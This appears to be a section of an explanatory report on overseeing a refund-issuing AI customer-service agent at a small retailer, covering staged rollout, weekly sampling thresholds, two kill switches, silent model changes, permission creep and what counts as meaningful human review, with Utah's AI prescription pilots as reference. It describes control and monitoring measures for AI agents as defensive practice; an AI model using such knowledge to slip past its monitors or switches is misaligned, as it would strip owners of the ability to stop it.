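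The renewal pilot has moved slowly. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan to start with 250 patients, with review in real time, and then move to 1,000, with review afterward. The pilot was in its first phase in April, and Tanner reported that it was still in that phase in early November. The company may be waiting for evidence before moving on, as it should in a staged rollout, but low demand or opposition could also explain the delay.

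Utah's medical licensing board recommended in April that the state suspend the renewal pilot, arguing that a patient needs a fresh clinical assessment at each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that officials replied by describing the state's vetting, which includes consulting specialists who practice in the field. That partly answers the safety concern, but if the board is right that renewals require a clinician, a good record in the first phase won't make them suitable for an AI system.

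Before it starts, the retailer writes its own rule for moving to the next stage. It must complete the full number of refunds in the current stage with no serious mistake and with losses within the limit. After a serious mistake, it goes back a stage.

### Monitoring the agent and switching it off

In the last stage, an employee checks 100 randomly chosen small refunds a week. The business can't rely on complaints instead, because customers who are refunded too much rarely complain.

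The retailer decides in advance to stop automatic refunds if the weekly sample contains three or more mistakes. If the true failure rate is 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 8% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, the check will catch it in about 88% of weeks. A trigger of two mistakes would catch problems sooner, but it would stop automatic refunds in about a quarter of weeks even if the rate was only 1%.

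The agent has two switches. One stops refunds but lets the agent keep answering questions, and the other turns it off and sends all messages to the staff inbox. The retailer names someone on every shift who can use either switch without asking the owner, because an employee who has to justify lost sales first will probably wait too long. Some events, such as the agent revealing a single address, call for immediate action whatever the sample shows. Staff also practice using the switches once a month so that they don't have to rely on the software firm, which may be unavailable on a Sunday.

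The retailer has nobody at work overnight, so it can't match the 30-minute response that OpenAI expects of its staff. A slower response is acceptable because the daily cap on refunds limits how much the retailer can lose. Without a cap, the retailer should turn off automatic refunds when the last employee goes home.

### Common failures

The retailer's test results apply only to the agent as it was when tested, and the model can change without the retailer choosing a new one. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A business that kept requesting the old model would have been using the new one.

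A newer model may be better in general but worse for a particular business. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on whole groups in the exam, and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At low effort, the newer model scored 74.3% and the older one 80.9%, although the margins of error overlap. The retailer should get the software firm to promise notice of changes. The retailer should then rerun the 640 consistency tests after each change, and return to next-day checks when the model is new. It should also run new tests when it changes its own returns policy.

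An agent's permissions tend to grow, as when someone lets it create discount codes during a sale and nobody removes the permission afterward. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets terms for Nolla that would prevent this. Nolla can't use its exemption for services outside its proposal, changes to the proposal need written approval from all parties, and the agreement lasts 12 months. The retailer could require the owner's signature for each new permission and have every permission expire after a year unless someone renews it.

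Reviewers who approve everything are harder to spot, because the records look the same as those of a careful reviewer. Utah's draft law defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of a specific output for a specific person, before it reaches that person, with authority to change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft lists five practices that don't count:

- checking only a sample
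- looking at an output only once the patient already has it
- verifying nothing more than that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information

By this standard, the later stages of Utah's own acne pilot don't include meaningful review. The draft still allows such systems under a state agreement, which the pilot has. But checking afterward can only limit how long a mistake goes on, so the retailer shouldn't count it as approval.

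Overload is the most likely of the five at the retailer. An employee can manage 15 approvals a day. If large refund requests rise tenfold after Christmas, the 150 approvals will take 10 hours a day, and the employee will start to skim them. The retailer should let customers wait or bring in a second reviewer.

It can also test its reviewers by adding ten deliberately wrong refund requests to the queue each month, without sending any money. The share they catch replaces the 80% in the earlier table, which was only a guess. Ten is a small sample, so a reviewer who catches all ten could still be missing about a quarter of real mistakes.

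Reviewers may do better if they reach their own decision before they see the agent's. Nonalgorithmic describes a study of a malpractice case in which about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only once, after an AI system had flagged it, while 53% sided against one who had also read it before it was flagged. This is only indirect support, because the study measured blame rather than accuracy.

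Logs help only if someone reads them, and in a small firm each employee can assume another is reading them. The retailer gives one person five hours a week to check the sample and asks that person to report each Friday how many refunds they checked and how many mistakes they found. If the report is missing, the owner knows the check didn't happen. Before buying, the retailer should also confirm that the software firm will let it see full conversations and the agent's actions, not just a monthly satisfaction score.

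### When a small firm should not deploy

A firm should keep an agent away from any task in which one mistake could seriously injure someone and nobody would catch it in time. Even 3,000 tests without a failure would not make using the agent there acceptable. The retailer can still use its agent for other questions, provided it can actually route the dangerous ones elsewhere.

The retailer should also refuse a product it can't control. If the software firm can't enforce a refund cap outside the model, provide logs or give the retailer its own off switch, the retailer would be relying on the failure rate alone, which its tests can't measure precisely enough.

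The law may rule out a use that passes every test. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system also needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, since a state can waive only its own rules. A retailer that wanted its agent to offer credit or screen job applicants would need to check which laws apply before writing any tests.

Supervising the agent through approvals and weekly checks takes the retailer about 40 hours a month, roughly a quarter of one employee's time. If the agent saves three minutes of staff time per conversation, it saves 1,000 hours, which easily justifies the supervision. A firm that wants those savings but can't spare the 40 hours shouldn't let the agent issue refunds.

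If the bicycle shop with eight employees has 300 conversations a month, an assistant saves it about 15 hours, which is as long as it would take to check 300 tests. So the shop probably shouldn't let the assistant issue refunds at all. But an employee can read all 300 conversations in about five hours a month, which would find mistakes that the retailer's weekly sample would miss.
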